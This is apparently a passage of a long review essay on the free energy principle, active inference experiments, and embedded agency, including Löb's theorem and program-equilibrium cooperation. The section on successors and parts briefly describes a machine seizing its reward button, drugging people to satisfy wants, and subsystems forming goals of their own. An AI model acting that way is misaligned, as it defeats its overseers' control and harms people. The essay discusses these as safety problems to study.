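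*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* replies that there is a continuum between the two uses. That seems reasonable, but stronger claims about real boundaries need more evidence. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes its own theory of agency, uses Markov blankets only to redescribe systems it has already identified as agents by other means. It explicitly denies that everything with a blanket is alive or an agent.

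### From states to paths

The path-based version removes one of the main mathematical problems. In the simplified cell, the inside and the water were correlated because both had responded to the membrane's past temperatures. This correlation disappears if we know the membrane's entire temperature history, because the only other influence on the inside is its own random noise, which is independent of the water. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) states the blanket condition this way, with the internal and external variables independent given the blanket's path.

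More generally, a blanket between paths does follow from the partition if the noise in each part is independent and the inside and outside start independent given the initial state of the blanket. This version doesn't need a steady state, so it could apply to an organism that grows and ages.

The theory still makes substantial assumptions. Someone has to divide the variables into four groups that influence each other only in the permitted ways. The proof fails if a common disturbance, such as radiation that passes through the membrane, affects the inside and the outside at once. The theory also has to match internal paths with beliefs about external ones, which again raises the question of why those beliefs should be attributed to the inside rather than the blanket.

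The free energy principle also doesn't explain where goals come from. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a sympathetic account, notes that the internal path represents beliefs about the outside over the same period, not about the future. It tentatively concludes that the principle isn't a theory of agency by itself. Active inference is such a theory, but it adds beliefs about the future, including preferences, and the rule that actions should minimise expected free energy. In this view, the principle inspired those additions but doesn't imply them.

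### Is it a truism?

Colombo and Wright (2018) report in *First principles in the life sciences* that authors have described the free energy principle as a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. Some critics conclude that it has no scientific content. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* calls it "fundamentally unscientific" and says it is ordinary feedback control passed off as new.

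Steven Byrnes makes a more careful case in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He agrees with the principle's proponents that it is a tautology, but asks whether it is useful. He compares it to Noether's theorem, by which every symmetry in the laws of physics has a matching conserved quantity. That theorem is also true by proof alone, but physicists keep needing it. For example, showing from scratch that a molecule floating alone in space keeps its angular momentum would take much the same work as proving the theorem. Byrnes knows of no claim about how the brain works that the free energy principle makes easier to understand.

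Byrnes illustrates this with thermostats. Suppose we set one thermostat to 18°C and another to 20°C, and wire them to a heater that runs only when both call for heat. If we think of the thermostats as switches, we can easily see that the heater will run below 18°C. This is much harder to work out if we think of them as devices that predict different temperatures. He adds that if someone says the principle implies that organisms do a certain thing, we can test this by trying to imagine a very simple system that keeps itself intact without doing it. If we can, the claim must depend on an additional assumption.

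*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that control theory suits machines that engineers design, but is less complete for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. A general framework could provide common definitions of goals and agency for all of them. This is possible, but the definitions will be worth adopting only if they reveal something about at least one of these systems that its specialists had missed.

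Defenders also compare the principle to Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of classical physics that derives a system's motion from an expression for its energy. As with the principle of least action, no experiment could refute the formulation itself. Friston and colleagues think the free energy principle is useful in the same way. An engineer writes down a model of the world and uses the principle to derive the equations for a machine that acts on it.

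The comparison with Hamiltonian mechanics answers the complaint that the free energy principle can't be falsified, but it is weaker evidence that the principle is valuable. Hamiltonian mechanics made hard problems in astronomy easier and later became part of quantum mechanics, and physicists used it even if they had no interest in defending it. An engineer can minimise free energy in a machine without believing that every organism does so, since the method came from statistics. Biehl and colleagues stress that their objections don't affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start.

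Critics accuse the free energy principle of being both trivially true and mathematically wrong, but these charges apply to different claims. One claim is mathematical, that any system meeting certain conditions can be read as performing inference. Defenders have made this claim easier to defend by adding conditions and weakening what "performing inference" means. The other claim, that living things meet these conditions, is empirical and could be false. Lancelot Da Costa accepts this distinction in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), writing that the principle may be falsifiable to the extent that its postulates refer to a specific class of phenomena. Each added condition also gives biologists one more thing to check before they can apply the principle to a cell.

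## Does active inference explain how agents act?

Active inference is easier to test than the free energy principle because it includes a rule for choosing actions. The agent has a goal distribution *g* that gives high probabilities to the observations it prefers. It picks the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*, a score based on the observations the policy will probably bring. This differs from variational free energy, which scores a belief after an observation has arrived.

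### Expected free energy

In one common version, the expected free energy of a policy π is

*G*(π) = −Σ *p*(*x* | π) ln *g*(*x*) − Σ *p*(*x* | π) D(*p*(*z* | *x*, π) ‖ *p*(*z* | π)),

where *x* is an observation, *z* is the hidden state, and both sums run over every observation the agent might receive. Without its minus sign, the first sum is expected utility, with ln *g*(*x*) as the utility of *x*. The second is the average amount by which the observation will change the agent's belief about the hidden state. An agent that minimises *G* therefore seeks both preferred observations and information.

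Suppose a rat has one move in a maze with two doors. Food is behind one and a mild shock is behind the other, and the rat considers both arrangements equally likely. It can open a door, look at a light that shows where the food is, or wait. Its goal distribution assigns a probability of 0.70 to food, 0.25 to nothing and 0.05 to a shock, and it has no preference about the light itself. Learning where the food is provides ln 2 ≈ 0.69 *nats* of information, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

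| Action | Expected utility | Information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the light | −1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Open a door | −1.68 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Wait | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

Opening a door is as informative as looking at the light, because the rat finds out where the food was. If the rat cared only about expected utility, it would have no preference between looking and waiting, and it would rather wait than gamble on a door. Because it also values information, it looks at the light, and it would rather gamble on a door than wait.

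Da Costa's group describes this as a principled way to balance exploring against exploiting what one already knows, without an ad hoc bonus for exploration. But the balance depends on how sharply *g* distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. If we multiply all the rat's utilities by three, waiting beats the gamble by 0.87 instead of 0.29. This exceeds the 0.69 nats of information, so the rat now prefers waiting to opening a door. In ordinary expected utility theory, multiplying every utility by three would not change the rat's choice. Someone using active inference still has to decide how much weight to give information, and does so implicitly, by choosing *g*.

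### The dark room

A well-known objection to the approach is that an agent trying to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston answers that surprise depends on what the agent expects, so an animal that expects to be fed will find hours of hunger in the dark very surprising. A new room also offers information, which gives the animal a reason to explore it.

This answer is sound, but it depends mostly on the goal distribution. Suppose our rat already knows where the food is, so it has nothing left to learn. If *g* assigns a probability of 0.90 to getting nothing and 0.09 to getting food, waiting has a utility of −0.11 and eating has a utility of −2.41, so the rat stays where it is. With the original *g*, it goes to eat. Saying that the rat leaves the dark room because it "expects" food is therefore much the same as saying that it wants food.

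Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *The utilitarian brain*, argue that what people want differs from what they expect too often for one concept to replace the other. A revolutionary may fight for a cause that she thinks is almost certain to fail. A doctor who orders a routine cancer test expects the patient to be healthy, but she should choose a test that rarely misses cancer, even if it gives more false alarms. Hemmatian and colleagues reject the reply that the revolutionary expects to be a good fighter for her ideals, because no behaviour could count against the theory if "expectation" were defined that broadly.

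Their criticism applies only to attempts to do without a separate notion of utility, and they exempt models that include a distribution of preferences, as the formula for *G* does. The rat that opens a door forecasts a 50% chance of a shock, while its goal distribution assigns a shock a probability of only 5%. Including preferences avoids the objection, but it means active inference still uses utility under another name.

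### Is expected utility a special case?

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) argues that expected utility theory is a special case of active inference. If every available policy brings the same amount of information, the second sum in *G* doesn't affect the choice, and the agent maximises the expected value of ln *g*. If the agent has no preferences among observations, it chooses the policy expected to bring the most information. This is the rule used in Bayesian experimental design, a statistical method for choosing the experiment expected to be most informative.

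They also derive a version of expected free energy from an assumption about physics, namely that a sufficiently detailed description of an agent's surroundings fixes everything the agent observes and does. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of a course of events *s* in those surroundings, and *p*(*a*) the probability that the agent takes action *a*. For any *s* in which the agent takes *a*, Bayes's rule gives *p*(*s* | *a*) = *p*(*s*)/*p*(*a*), so

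ln *p*(*s* | *a*) − ln *p*(*s*) = −ln *p*(*a*).

Da Costa and colleagues interpret *p*(*s* | *a*) as the agent's predictions and *p*(*s*) as its preferences. The left side then measures how much the agent's predictions differ from its preferences, and the difference is always smaller for actions the agent is more likely to take.

Suppose a man takes the bus to work on 80% of days and walks on the others. The expected free energy is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for the bus and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 for walking. On this interpretation, he prefers what happens when he takes the bus, but only because he usually takes it. The derivation would still hold if he hated the bus and took it because of a bad knee. Da Costa and colleagues conclude that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with *some* predictions and preferences. This conclusion has the same weakness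 as the result that every policy maximises some utility function.

*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) re-examines examples that supporters of active inference had used to show its advantages. In the first, an agent has two moves in a T-shaped maze, where a cue shows which arm contains the reward. That arm is worth 1, the other holds a punishment of −1, and the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. An agent that maximises expected utility uses its first move to check the cue, because checking it and then collecting the reward is worth 1, while entering an arm at random is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The supporters had said that such an agent would be indifferent to the cue, but it would ignore the cue only if it had to fix its second move before seeing it.

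In the second example, the agent can correct a mistake. It collects a total of 2 if its first guess is right, 0 if that guess is wrong, and 1 if it checks the cue first. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between guessing and checking. Economists usually assume that each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of reward, the expected utility is 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71 for guessing and 1 for checking.

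Kuhn then describes a case in which expected utility seems to do better. A paraglider can try to climb a mountain 1 km high, with a 60% chance of reaching the top, or one 1.5 km high, with a 40% chance. If she fails, she ends up at a height of 0. An active inference agent whose utilities equal the heights in kilometres is indifferent, because the average height is 0.6 km either way and both climbs are equally informative. A cautious utility maximiser, whose utility is the square root of height, picks the safer mountain because its expected utility is 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the higher one. The active inference agent would make the same choice if it had the same utilities, but it would then need a subjective utility function, which Kuhn thinks is hard to reconcile with a theory that claims to start from physics.

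Active inference also permits choices that expected utility theory forbids. Suppose a woman likes tea and coffee equally. By the independence axiom, she should be just as happy to let a coin decide. But if she can't see which drink she will get until it arrives, she gains 0.69 nats of information from its arrival after a coin toss. The toss therefore has lower expected free energy than choosing either drink. If her goal distribution *g* gives coffee 70% and tea 30%, her best policy is to choose at random, with a 70% chance of coffee. An expected-utility maximiser with utility ln *g*, the log of that distribution, would always choose coffee.

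As normally applied, neither theory contains the other. We could make expected utility theory cover curiosity by treating knowledge as part of the outcome, and make active inference cover caution by adjusting *g*, but each change makes the theory rule out less. Kuhn shows that the two theories become more similar if we limit how much a utility maximiser can deliberate. With suitably matched preferences, the limited agent behaves exactly like an active inference agent, provided that both can see the state of the world. If the state is hidden, active inference adds a penalty for ambiguous observations, which the limited utility maximiser lacks.

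### Four formulas for one quantity

Theorists have written expected free energy in several ways and often treated them as interchangeable. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, examined four of them:

- *Information gain and pragmatic value* is the formula for *G* above.
- *Risk over observations plus ambiguity* adds the distance between predicted and preferred observations to the ambiguity, which is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state.
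- *Risk over states plus ambiguity* compares predicted and preferred hidden states instead.
- *Expected energy minus entropy* rewards the agent for reaching preferred states and for keeping its options open.

The first two are always equal. If the agent's goals and its forecasts use the same account of how states produce observations, the last two are also equal, and at least as large as the first two. The two pairs are equal if observations fully reveal the state.

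When observations do lose information, the choice of formula can change what an agent does. In a room with a broken thermometer that reads "warm" half the time whatever the temperature, an agent that scores hidden states by how warm they are will turn on the heating, but an agent that scores observations will be indifferent, because heating the room doesn't affect the readings.

Champion and colleagues also found that preferences over observations can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a better thermometer reads "warm" 60% of the time in a warm room and 40% of the time in a cold one. It can't read "warm" more than 60% of the time in any room, but an agent might want "warm" readings 80% of the time. To match that preference, the agent's preferences over states would have to assign a probability of 200% to a warm room and −100% to a cold one.

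One could avoid these problems by choosing one formula as the definition. Risk over states plus ambiguity has a published justification, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. But an agent that minimises this formula doesn't necessarily minimise the first two. All four formulas can be related to risk over observations plus ambiguity, but Champion and colleagues know of no rigorous justification for using it as the definition.

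Friston and his co-authors have derived the formulas together for systems with almost no random fluctuations. In such systems, states determine observations, so the ambiguity term is redundant. It is also redundant in the derivation from physics by Da Costa and colleagues, who assume that the agent's surroundings determine what it observes. Modellers keep the term because it makes agents seek clear evidence, as a man might look for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see whether they are there. Seeking clear evidence is a sensible feature for a model, but the derivations don't explain why an agent with ambiguous observations should do it.

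### Neurons that separate two signals

In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) set out to predict how neurons would change. They acknowledge that showing only that data *can* be described as free energy minimisation would not validate the principle.

Researchers grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32. The stimulation depended on two hidden sources that switched on and off at random. Each of the first 16 inputs copied source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%, and the other 16 had these probabilities reversed. Separating the sources from these mixed inputs is like following one of two speakers at a noisy party. Over 100 sessions, some groups of neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source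 2, without any reward for doing so.

The researchers modelled the culture as a simple network with one layer of connections. They had previously proved that such a network minimises a quantity equivalent to variational free energy, with the neurons' firing thresholds corresponding to prior beliefs about how often each source is on. The model predicted that networks that were too excitable, or not excitable enough, would learn badly, because their thresholds would correspond to a prior belief that each source was on 80% or 20% of the time instead of 50%. Drugs that raised or lowered excitability did disrupt learning.

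The more demanding test used data from only the first 10 sessions to predict the other 90. In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted over 80% of the neurons' responses in the last session. However, the researchers estimated the connections from the neurons' activity, using the same kind of network model that made the predictions, rather than measuring them directly.

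These results support one process theory, made up of that network model and its rule for changing connections, rather than the free energy principle itself. Someone could have made the same predictions from the network's equations without knowing about free energy. The experiment doesn't test expected free energy, because the neurons' responses had no effect on the inputs they received.

### Pong in a dish

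In the DishBrain experiment, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected cultures of mouse or human cortical cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong, so that the neurons' activity affected their inputs (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and activity in two other regions moved the paddle up or down. The culture received a brief, predictable pulse across all the electrodes after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. The researchers reasoned that if neurons act to make their inputs predictable, they should learn to hit the ball.

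The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15 in 399 sessions. Average rallies became longer when mouse or human cells received information about the game. Rallies didn't lengthen in the control sessions, which included dishes without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. Human cells started worse than most of the controls and finished better than all of them. The 239 sessions in the two learning groups came from only 20 cultures, so they are not 239 independent tests.

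A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. After a miss, some cultures received the original stimulation, some received silence, and some received no feedback, with the ball bouncing back and play continuing. Only the first group improved significantly over time, although the silence group did better in the later period than the no-feedback group.

This supports the claim that feedback matters, but the two signals differed in more than predictability. The signal after a miss lasted 40 times as long as the signal after a hit and had a different frequency, so the neurons might have adapted to something other than its unpredictability. A better test would give some cultures equally long stimulation after every miss, but in an identical pattern each time. If they learned equally well, that would count against the explanation based on unpredictability. Yaron, Zhang and colleagues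 (2025) point out in *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* that other researchers had also used electrical feedback to get cultured neurons to control simulated animals. Learning of this kind therefore isn't in itself a distinctive prediction of active inference.

Much of the public argument was about the word "sentience", which Kagan and colleagues defined as "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a reply by thirty researchers, describes a widespread negative reaction among scientists. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre liked the study but called what the neurons did "simple" circuit responses. The definition is very broad, and most readers will take "sentience" to mean something like the capacity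 to feel. Objections to the word don't change the experimental result that the rallies got longer.

It is also uncertain how far results from neurons grown in dishes apply to brains. Yaron and colleagues note that these cultures lack the brain's architecture and the structured input it normally receives, and that their spontaneous activity can differ from the brain's.

### Choosing a path through the forest

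*The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested active inference on people. Twenty-five participants collected apples, which they could later exchange for money, in a forest with two paths. The safe path always gave 6 apples. The risky path gave between 0 and 12, with much better odds in one context than in the other, and the context changed at random between trials. On some trials, participants could give a ranger one apple to learn the context.

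After each person had completed 120 trials, the researchers compared an active inference model with two basic reinforcement learning models, using a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The active inference model fitted people's choices best and, in particular, captured their strong tendency to ask the ranger.

But a person who only wanted apples would also ask. Based on the odds Zhang and colleagues report, the risky path gave an average of 9.6 apples in the good context and 2.4 in the bad one. Someone who knew this could ask, take the risky path only in the good context, and average (9.6 + 6)/2 − 1 = 6.8 apples. Without asking, both paths averaged 6. Valuing information for its own sake may explain why people explored before they had learned the odds, but it isn't needed to explain why they kept asking afterwards.

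The active inference model had five adjustable parameters, three of which set the weights on reward and on two kinds of information. If people had valued information twice as much as the standard formula implies, the fitted weights would have changed to match. The rival models had two and three parameters, none of which set a weight on information. The comparison therefore suggests that a model that includes curiosity fits better than basic models without it. Testing whether people follow expected free energy in particular would require comparing the active inference model with reinforcement learning models that have their own exploration bonuses.

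The model also failed to capture that, even late in the experiment, people occasionally took the risky path when they knew the context was bad. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they had forgotten the odds and wanted to check them again.

### What would count as distinctive evidence?

*Prediction in action*, a review of the evidence, lists predictions that set active inference apart from theories based on reward, utility or motor commands. One is that people choosing between equally good options will take the more informative one, as the rat did when it looked at the light. Another is that they will choose more randomly when they are less sure which policy is best.

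In active inference, the brain moves an arm by predicting the sensations the arm would produce in its new position, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction comes true. In many other theories, the brain sends commands to the muscles instead. Active inference requires the brain to start with an overoptimistic belief about where the arm is. The brain must also weaken the signals showing that the arm hasn't moved yet, or it would correct the belief instead of moving the arm. The review therefore counts a non-specific weakening of sensation before movement begins as a distinctive prediction of active inference.

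Existing studies are broadly consistent with some of these predictions, but *Prediction in action* calls the support "fragmentary", mainly because few researchers designed experiments to distinguish active inference from competing theories. More papers of the same kind won't fix this. *A Living Meta-Analysis Architecture for Active Inference* (2026) estimates that the literature has grown by about 20% a year since 2005, but no earlier automated system tracked the evidence for each hypothesis across the field.

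Adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories agree on a test, could help. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, by Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, has Friston as a coauthor, along with Giulio Tononi and Cyriel Pennartz, who have developed competing theories of consciousness. But that project is about awareness, so its results would not show whether expected free energy predicts people's choices.

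### Can predictive coding fail?

Predictive coding makes more definite claims about the brain than active inference does. In its basic form, an expected sight or sound produces little prediction error and so little neural response. An experiment in which expected stimuli produced the largest responses would seem to refute it. But its defenders can answer that the brain gives more weight, or *precision*, to errors about expected stimuli, so a small error would produce a large response.

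In *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?*, Bowman, Collins and colleagues (2023) argue that higher precision makes a response larger, earlier and higher in frequency. If the response to an expected sound is larger but no earlier or higher in frequency, precision can't be the explanation. Predictive coding can therefore fail a test even after its defenders have added precision to it.

Recent recordings from visual cortex count against common versions of predictive coding, though not against the free energy principle itself. *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* recorded neurons in mice and nonhuman primates as they viewed sequences that ended in a change, repeated until the change was highly predictable. More than half of the neurons still responded mainly to this predictable change, even in higher areas of the cortex that should have anticipated it. Responses to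 real violations of the learned pattern appeared only in those higher areas. These error signals looked like feedback, whereas standard predictive coding requires them to travel forward from lower areas. The study also found no sign that inhibitory cells subtract predictions from incoming signals.

A large group of neuroscientists is now testing whether the cortex has a single mechanism for prediction. As part of the project, Aizenbud, Westerberg and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*. They found agreement that signals from higher areas and inhibitory cells shape the response to a mismatch, but the roles of cortical layers varied between senses, and the order in which areas process signals varied between species. Members of the group wrote in The Transmitter that the brain may use a "bag of models", switching between strategies as circumstances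 change.

Their experiment compares several kinds of surprise in mice. According to the Allen Institute's *Detailed experimental plan*, a striped pattern may change its orientation, fail to appear, or last for 150 or 350 milliseconds instead of the usual 250. In another session, the mouse runs on a wheel while a scene moves past, usually at the mouse's own speed but sometimes not. These surprises should produce similar patterns of activity in the same circuits if one mechanism handles every kind of prediction, and different patterns if the cortex has several mechanisms. Recording began in April 2025, and the group has so far described only pilot data.

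If the brain used a bag of models, the free energy principle would be less useful to neuroscientists, who would need a separate process theory for each mechanism and would have to work out when the brain uses each one.

### Active inference in AI

Engineers have built active inference agents for robots and for standard reinforcement learning problems. But none of the leading general-purpose AI systems of 2025 and 2026 is known to choose its actions by calculating expected free energy. Developers train these systems to predict text and then improve them with reinforcement learning.

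Supporters of active inference see its built-in curiosity as an advantage. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* says that reinforcement learning has no built-in way to explore, so programmers have to add one, for example by making the agent sometimes act at random. This is true of simple algorithms but not of every reward maximiser. AIXI, as we saw, tries an unfamiliar button without any added bonus for exploring if it has enough presses left to benefit from what it learns.

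One obstacle is the amount of computation required. If an agent has four possible actions at each of 20 steps, it has to score about a trillion sequences. Champion and colleagues describe ways to search only the promising ones, including a form of the tree search that game-playing programs use. Reinforcement learning agents that plan ahead have the same problem, so it doesn't fully explain why active inference has been less successful.

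A more specific difficulty is how to set an agent's goals. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that active inference could make AI safer, because a designer can write the agent's goals directly into its world-model and then explain all its behaviour in terms of that model. That is practical in a maze, where the designer knows what each state means. But Champion and colleagues warn that when a neural network learns its own hidden states from data, those states may be too tangled for anyone to specify which ones the agent should prefer. The designer can state preferences over observations instead, but the agent may then have no reason to fix a problem that its sensors don't detect.

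Universality wouldn't by itself give active inference an advantage over other methods. If we can rewrite a reinforcement learning algorithm as an active inference algorithm that behaves identically, the new version will perform no better or worse. To gain an advantage, the agent would need a better world-model or a better way of learning one. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't specify which representations of the world make highly intelligent behaviour possible. Mainstream AI developers have made much of their progress on that problem, by training very large networks to learn useful representations.

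## What happens when an agent is part of the world it reasons about?

AIXI stands outside its environment, but a real agent is made of the same material as everything around it. It is smaller than the world it has to understand, may have copies in that world, and can alter its own parts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey written at MIRI, calls such an agent *embedded* and divides the problems it faces into four: choosing an action, modelling the world, trusting successors, and keeping its own parts working towards one goal.

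### Choosing without a boundary

Suppose a program is designed to get as much money as possible and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It has access to its own source code, so it can work out that it will take the $10. To compare its options, it also has to calculate what it would get if it took the $5. Conditional probability gives no answer, because the formula divides by the probability that the program takes the $5, which is zero.

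A program that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each note would bring, takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the program proved this, it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because in logic "if I take the $10, I get nothing" holds whenever the program doesn't take the $10. Löb's theorem, explained below, shows that this circular reasoning yields a real proof, so a program that searches for long enough takes the $5.

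Occasionally acting at random would give the program experience of both notes, but such experience can mislead. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. A random theft may have no bad consequences for her, since nobody could have predicted it, and she may learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if stealing were her policy, the interviewer would see this in her code and turn her away.

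The outcome of a choice can also depend on what the agent would have done if it had seen something else. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If the card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½ and she loses only 25 cents. She therefore does better by choosing a policy before she sees the card. Updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, recommends this. To do it in general, she would have to foresee every situation she might meet, which an agent much smaller than its world can't do.

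### A world larger than the model

Bayesian learners start with a list of hypotheses and shift their confidence towards the ones that fit the evidence. A detailed description of an embedded agent's world would have to include the agent itself, so the agent can't store even one such description, and the true hypothesis is missing from its list.

Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, but the coin is really fair. Each head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. A lead of ten heads, which is not unusual after 100 tosses, makes the agent more than 1,000 to 1 sure that the coin favours heads. Tails eventually get ahead, and the agent keeps swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other forever. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian's total prediction error is never much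 worse than that of the best hypothesis on its list. But its beliefs about hidden causes can be arbitrarily bad, and it needs those beliefs when it acts.

Sometimes no accurate model can exist. For example, no map can correctly show the final route of an unfinished road if the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. Players of rock, paper, scissors face a similar problem when they try to predict each other. The reflective oracles in embedded versions of AIXI avoid such contradictions, but only for agents with unlimited computing power.

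### Successors and parts

An agent that can't foresee everything must leave some decisions to its later self or to a machine it builds. A driver heading to a new city plans her route but leaves the details of what she does there to her later self. A successor cleverer than the agent is harder to trust, because the agent can't check its choices in advance.

Specifying a successor's goals is also hard. If programmers reward a machine by pressing a button, a capable machine may seize the button. Daniel Dewey proposes having the machine judge plans by the standard behind the rewards, under which seizing the button would be worthless. But if that standard is "give people what they want", the machine might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

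Similar conflicts can arise inside an agent. A house-building machine may assign the staircase to a subsystem. If the subsystem is designed to improve only the stairs, it may make the rest of the house worse to do so. If it is designed to improve the whole house, it is a second house builder, and the machine has not simplified its task.

Developers can also create such subsystems by accident when they search a huge space of programs for one that performs well. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things. Testing offers limited protection. Suppose we want a program that prints only 1s, and we can't understand its code. Some programs print a 0 only after a long run of 1s, and the longest such run among programs of a given length grows faster with that length than any computable function. We therefore have no general way to calculate how long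 to test.

### Löb's theorem

Let □*P* mean that some fixed system of arithmetic can prove the statement *P*. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

If the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. This is surprising, because it seems modest to assume that whatever the system proves is true. For example, if the system could prove "if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 3", it could also prove that 1 + 1 = 3. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

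Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor with the same rule and axioms. Let *P* be "pressing the red button is safe". The successor will press the button only if it proves *P*, so the first machine must prove that *P* is true if it is provable (□*P* → *P*). By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can prove *P*. It would have to check each of the successor's actions itself, which defeats the purpose of having a successor.

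The machine could use stronger axioms than its successor, including an axiom that the successor's axioms prove only true statements. But the successor would then have to give its own successor even weaker axioms, and each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013.

Trusting a successor without proof can also go wrong. Suppose a machine wants somebody to press a button eventually, and each day it can leave the job until tomorrow. If its designers make it trust its later self, it can always justify waiting, and it never presses the button.

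People trust their later selves without proving anything, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect anyone to write future AI systems in formal logic. The theorem shows only that one natural way to formalise "trust whatever reasons as I do" leads to contradiction, so anyone who wants a mathematical guarantee about a self-improving machine needs a different formalisation.

### Programs that read each other

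Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the identical twins faced, are programs that can read each other's source code. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will cooperate, but adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect them to wait for each other and then defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, without giving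 hints, and all of them got the answer wrong at first.

In fact they cooperate. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. By the design of the programs, □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*.
2. A proof that both cooperate would yield a proof of each, so □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. The system can prove step 2 by examining the programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "*A* and *B*".
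4. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

A FairBot whose axioms prove only true statements never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Unlike the identical twins in functional decision theory, two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Their weakness is that they also cooperate with programs that would cooperate with anyone. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that takes advantage of such opponents by defecting but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

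The theorem can also produce bad outcomes. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. If two of these programs play each other and can search long enough, each proves that the other will defect, and both defect, even though the program seems more generous than FairBot.

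The original FairBot may search forever for a proof. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two FairBots that search only proofs of up to *k* symbols will cooperate if *k* is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean code in about two months.

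Duclaux and colleagues also showed that, in their proof system, a limited FairBot defects against the seemingly generous program, which cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

Nobody yet knows how large *k* has to be. Löb's theorem turns one proof into another, and Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the second proof can be than the first. An explicit bound would show whether two FairBots could cooperate on a real computer or would need proofs too long for any computer to find. Some other match-ups that Duclaux and colleagues studied depend on whether a program can prove, within its limit, that a search for a proof of some false statement will fail.

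### Prices for unproved statements

An agent that can neither prove nor disprove a mathematical claim still has to act, so it needs degrees of belief about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for them. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Uncertainty about such facts is *logical uncertainty*, and an agent can reduce it just by thinking.

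*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these beliefs as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 70 cents represents a belief of 70%. A slow process proves one theorem after another. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, she has risked only $5, and she gains 50 cents a day forever after.

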